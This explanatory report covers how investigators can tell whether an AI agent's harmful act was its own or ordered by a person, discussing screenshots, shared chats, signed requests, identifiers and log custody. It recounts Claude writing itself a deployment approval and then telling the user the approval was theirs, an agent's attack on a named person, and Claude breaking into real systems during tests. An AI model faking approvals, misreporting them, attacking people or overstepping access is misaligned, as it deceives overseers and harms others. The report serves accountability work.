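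Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the screening rose only 1.7-fold. Agents may have been misbehaving more often, more people may have been using agents, including OpenClaw, or users may have become better at documenting what went wrong. Nobody can calculate how often agents misbehave without knowing how many sessions were uneventful.

A screenshot is especially weak evidence of autonomy because the person who posts it chooses where it starts. If a user writes "pretend you want to escape" and crops that line out, the rest can be a genuine transcript of a model that seems to want to escape. The user could also have put the instruction in a persona file that never appears on screen. A model given only the cropped image has no access to the missing text. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told their scoring model to mark down jokes, promotions and posts with unclear context,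 but they acknowledge that some fakes may have got through.

Links to shared chats are better evidence because the chatbot's company hosts the text, so the user cannot doctor it. The shared chat may still leave out settings that the user saved elsewhere. The researchers recommend that future work prioritize such links.

Even a full transcript can mislead a reader. The post describes a case in which Claude wrote itself a message approving the release of a website ("Please deploy"), acted on it, and then told the user that the approval had come from them. A reader who trusted Claude's account would have classified the release as human-directed.

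MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh received the highest score, 8. The researchers write that further investigation appeared to point to the agent's own misalignment rather than malicious prompting, and that the prompt its owner shared was not designed to cause such behavior. But an owner who had ordered the attack could have shared the same prompt, so the score adds no independent evidence.

### Signatures, identifiers and owners

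Several schemes aim to establish which agent sent a request and who is responsible for it. A signed request works like this:

1. The agent's software creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the other.
2. For each request, it uses the private key to calculate a signature from details such as the web address and the time.
3. The site checks the signature with the public key. If the details have changed or another key made the signature, the check fails.

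Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard backed by the internet company Cloudflare, applies this method to automated visitors. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in a similar way in 2025. OpenAI holds the signing key, so a valid signature identifies the company and its product but not the customer using the agent.

Signatures would have limited the damage when Moltbook exposed its agents' API keys. A site that checks signatures needs to store only public keys, which cannot be used to sign. Someone who breaks into the agent's own machine could still steal the private key.

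An agent identifier is a label for an individual agent, and it may also record the agent's model and operator. Identifiers would help when one company or person runs thousands of agents at once. On the message board, OpenAI's agents used names they had made up, and Wijk and colleagues had to match messages to transcripts afterward. An identifier issued by OpenAI and attached to each message would have made the matching much easier.

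A verified owner is a person or organisation that has proved control of an agent, as Moltbook's users did by posting on Twitter. Zerhoudi and colleagues had owner information for every agent profile in their data but still concluded that they could not tell who had decided on a post. The owner's key signs a dictated post the same way as an unprompted one. Identity records show whom to ask for the logs and whom to hold responsible, but not what the logs contain.

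Signatures could provide direct evidence of human direction if people signed their approvals separately. For example, an operator might approve a draft on a phone, using a key that the agent cannot access. A valid signature would show that someone using the phone had authorised the post, but its absence would show very little, because an operator who wanted to deny giving an order would not sign it.

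### Who holds the records

No single party normally has everything an investigator needs.

| Record | Usual holder | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent to and from the model | The model's provider | Other providers' models, deleted records, the operator's real purpose |
| Persona file, memory and private chats | The operator | Anything the operator has changed or deleted |
| Logins, requests and signatures | The site where the agent acted | The instructions behind each request |
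| Complete test runs | The laboratory or evaluator | Activity lost in resets or disguised by agents |

A company can miss incidents recorded in its own logs, so its statement that it found no human order, or no rogue agent, is only as reliable as its search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. It had overlooked another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no further cases as serious.

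Outsiders also depend on companies to keep records and grant access to them. IST reports that a group of US state attorneys general instructed OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face incident. Many disputes over a single agent will never attract such official attention, and a provider may have deleted the relevant prompts by the time someone asks for them.

Using several model providers splits the record of an agent's activity among them, as MJ Rathbun's operator intended. One provider's log can still be very informative, because the agent's software has to send the model all the context it needs with each call. An investigator who obtains the call that produced a hostile post can see everything the model was given before it wrote the post.

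But the operator's original instruction may no longer be in that text. Suppose an operator tells an agent running on one company's model to "go after" a critic, and the agent saves a note that reads "Priority: expose hypocrisy in open source". The next day, the agent runs on another company's model, reads the note and writes the attack. The second company's log shows an agent pursuing what looks like its own plan, and only the first company's log contains the instruction.

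If a model runs on the operator's own computer, the provider may have no log. The operator's files may then be the only record of the instructions, and the operator may have the most to gain from changing them. Software can make later changes detectable by sending a third party a hash of each log entry (a short code calculated from its text) as soon as it writes the entry. If someone edits the entry afterwards, its hash will no longer match the one the third party holds. However, this protects only what the software recorded, and an operator who plans to give a secret order can switch off the logging first.
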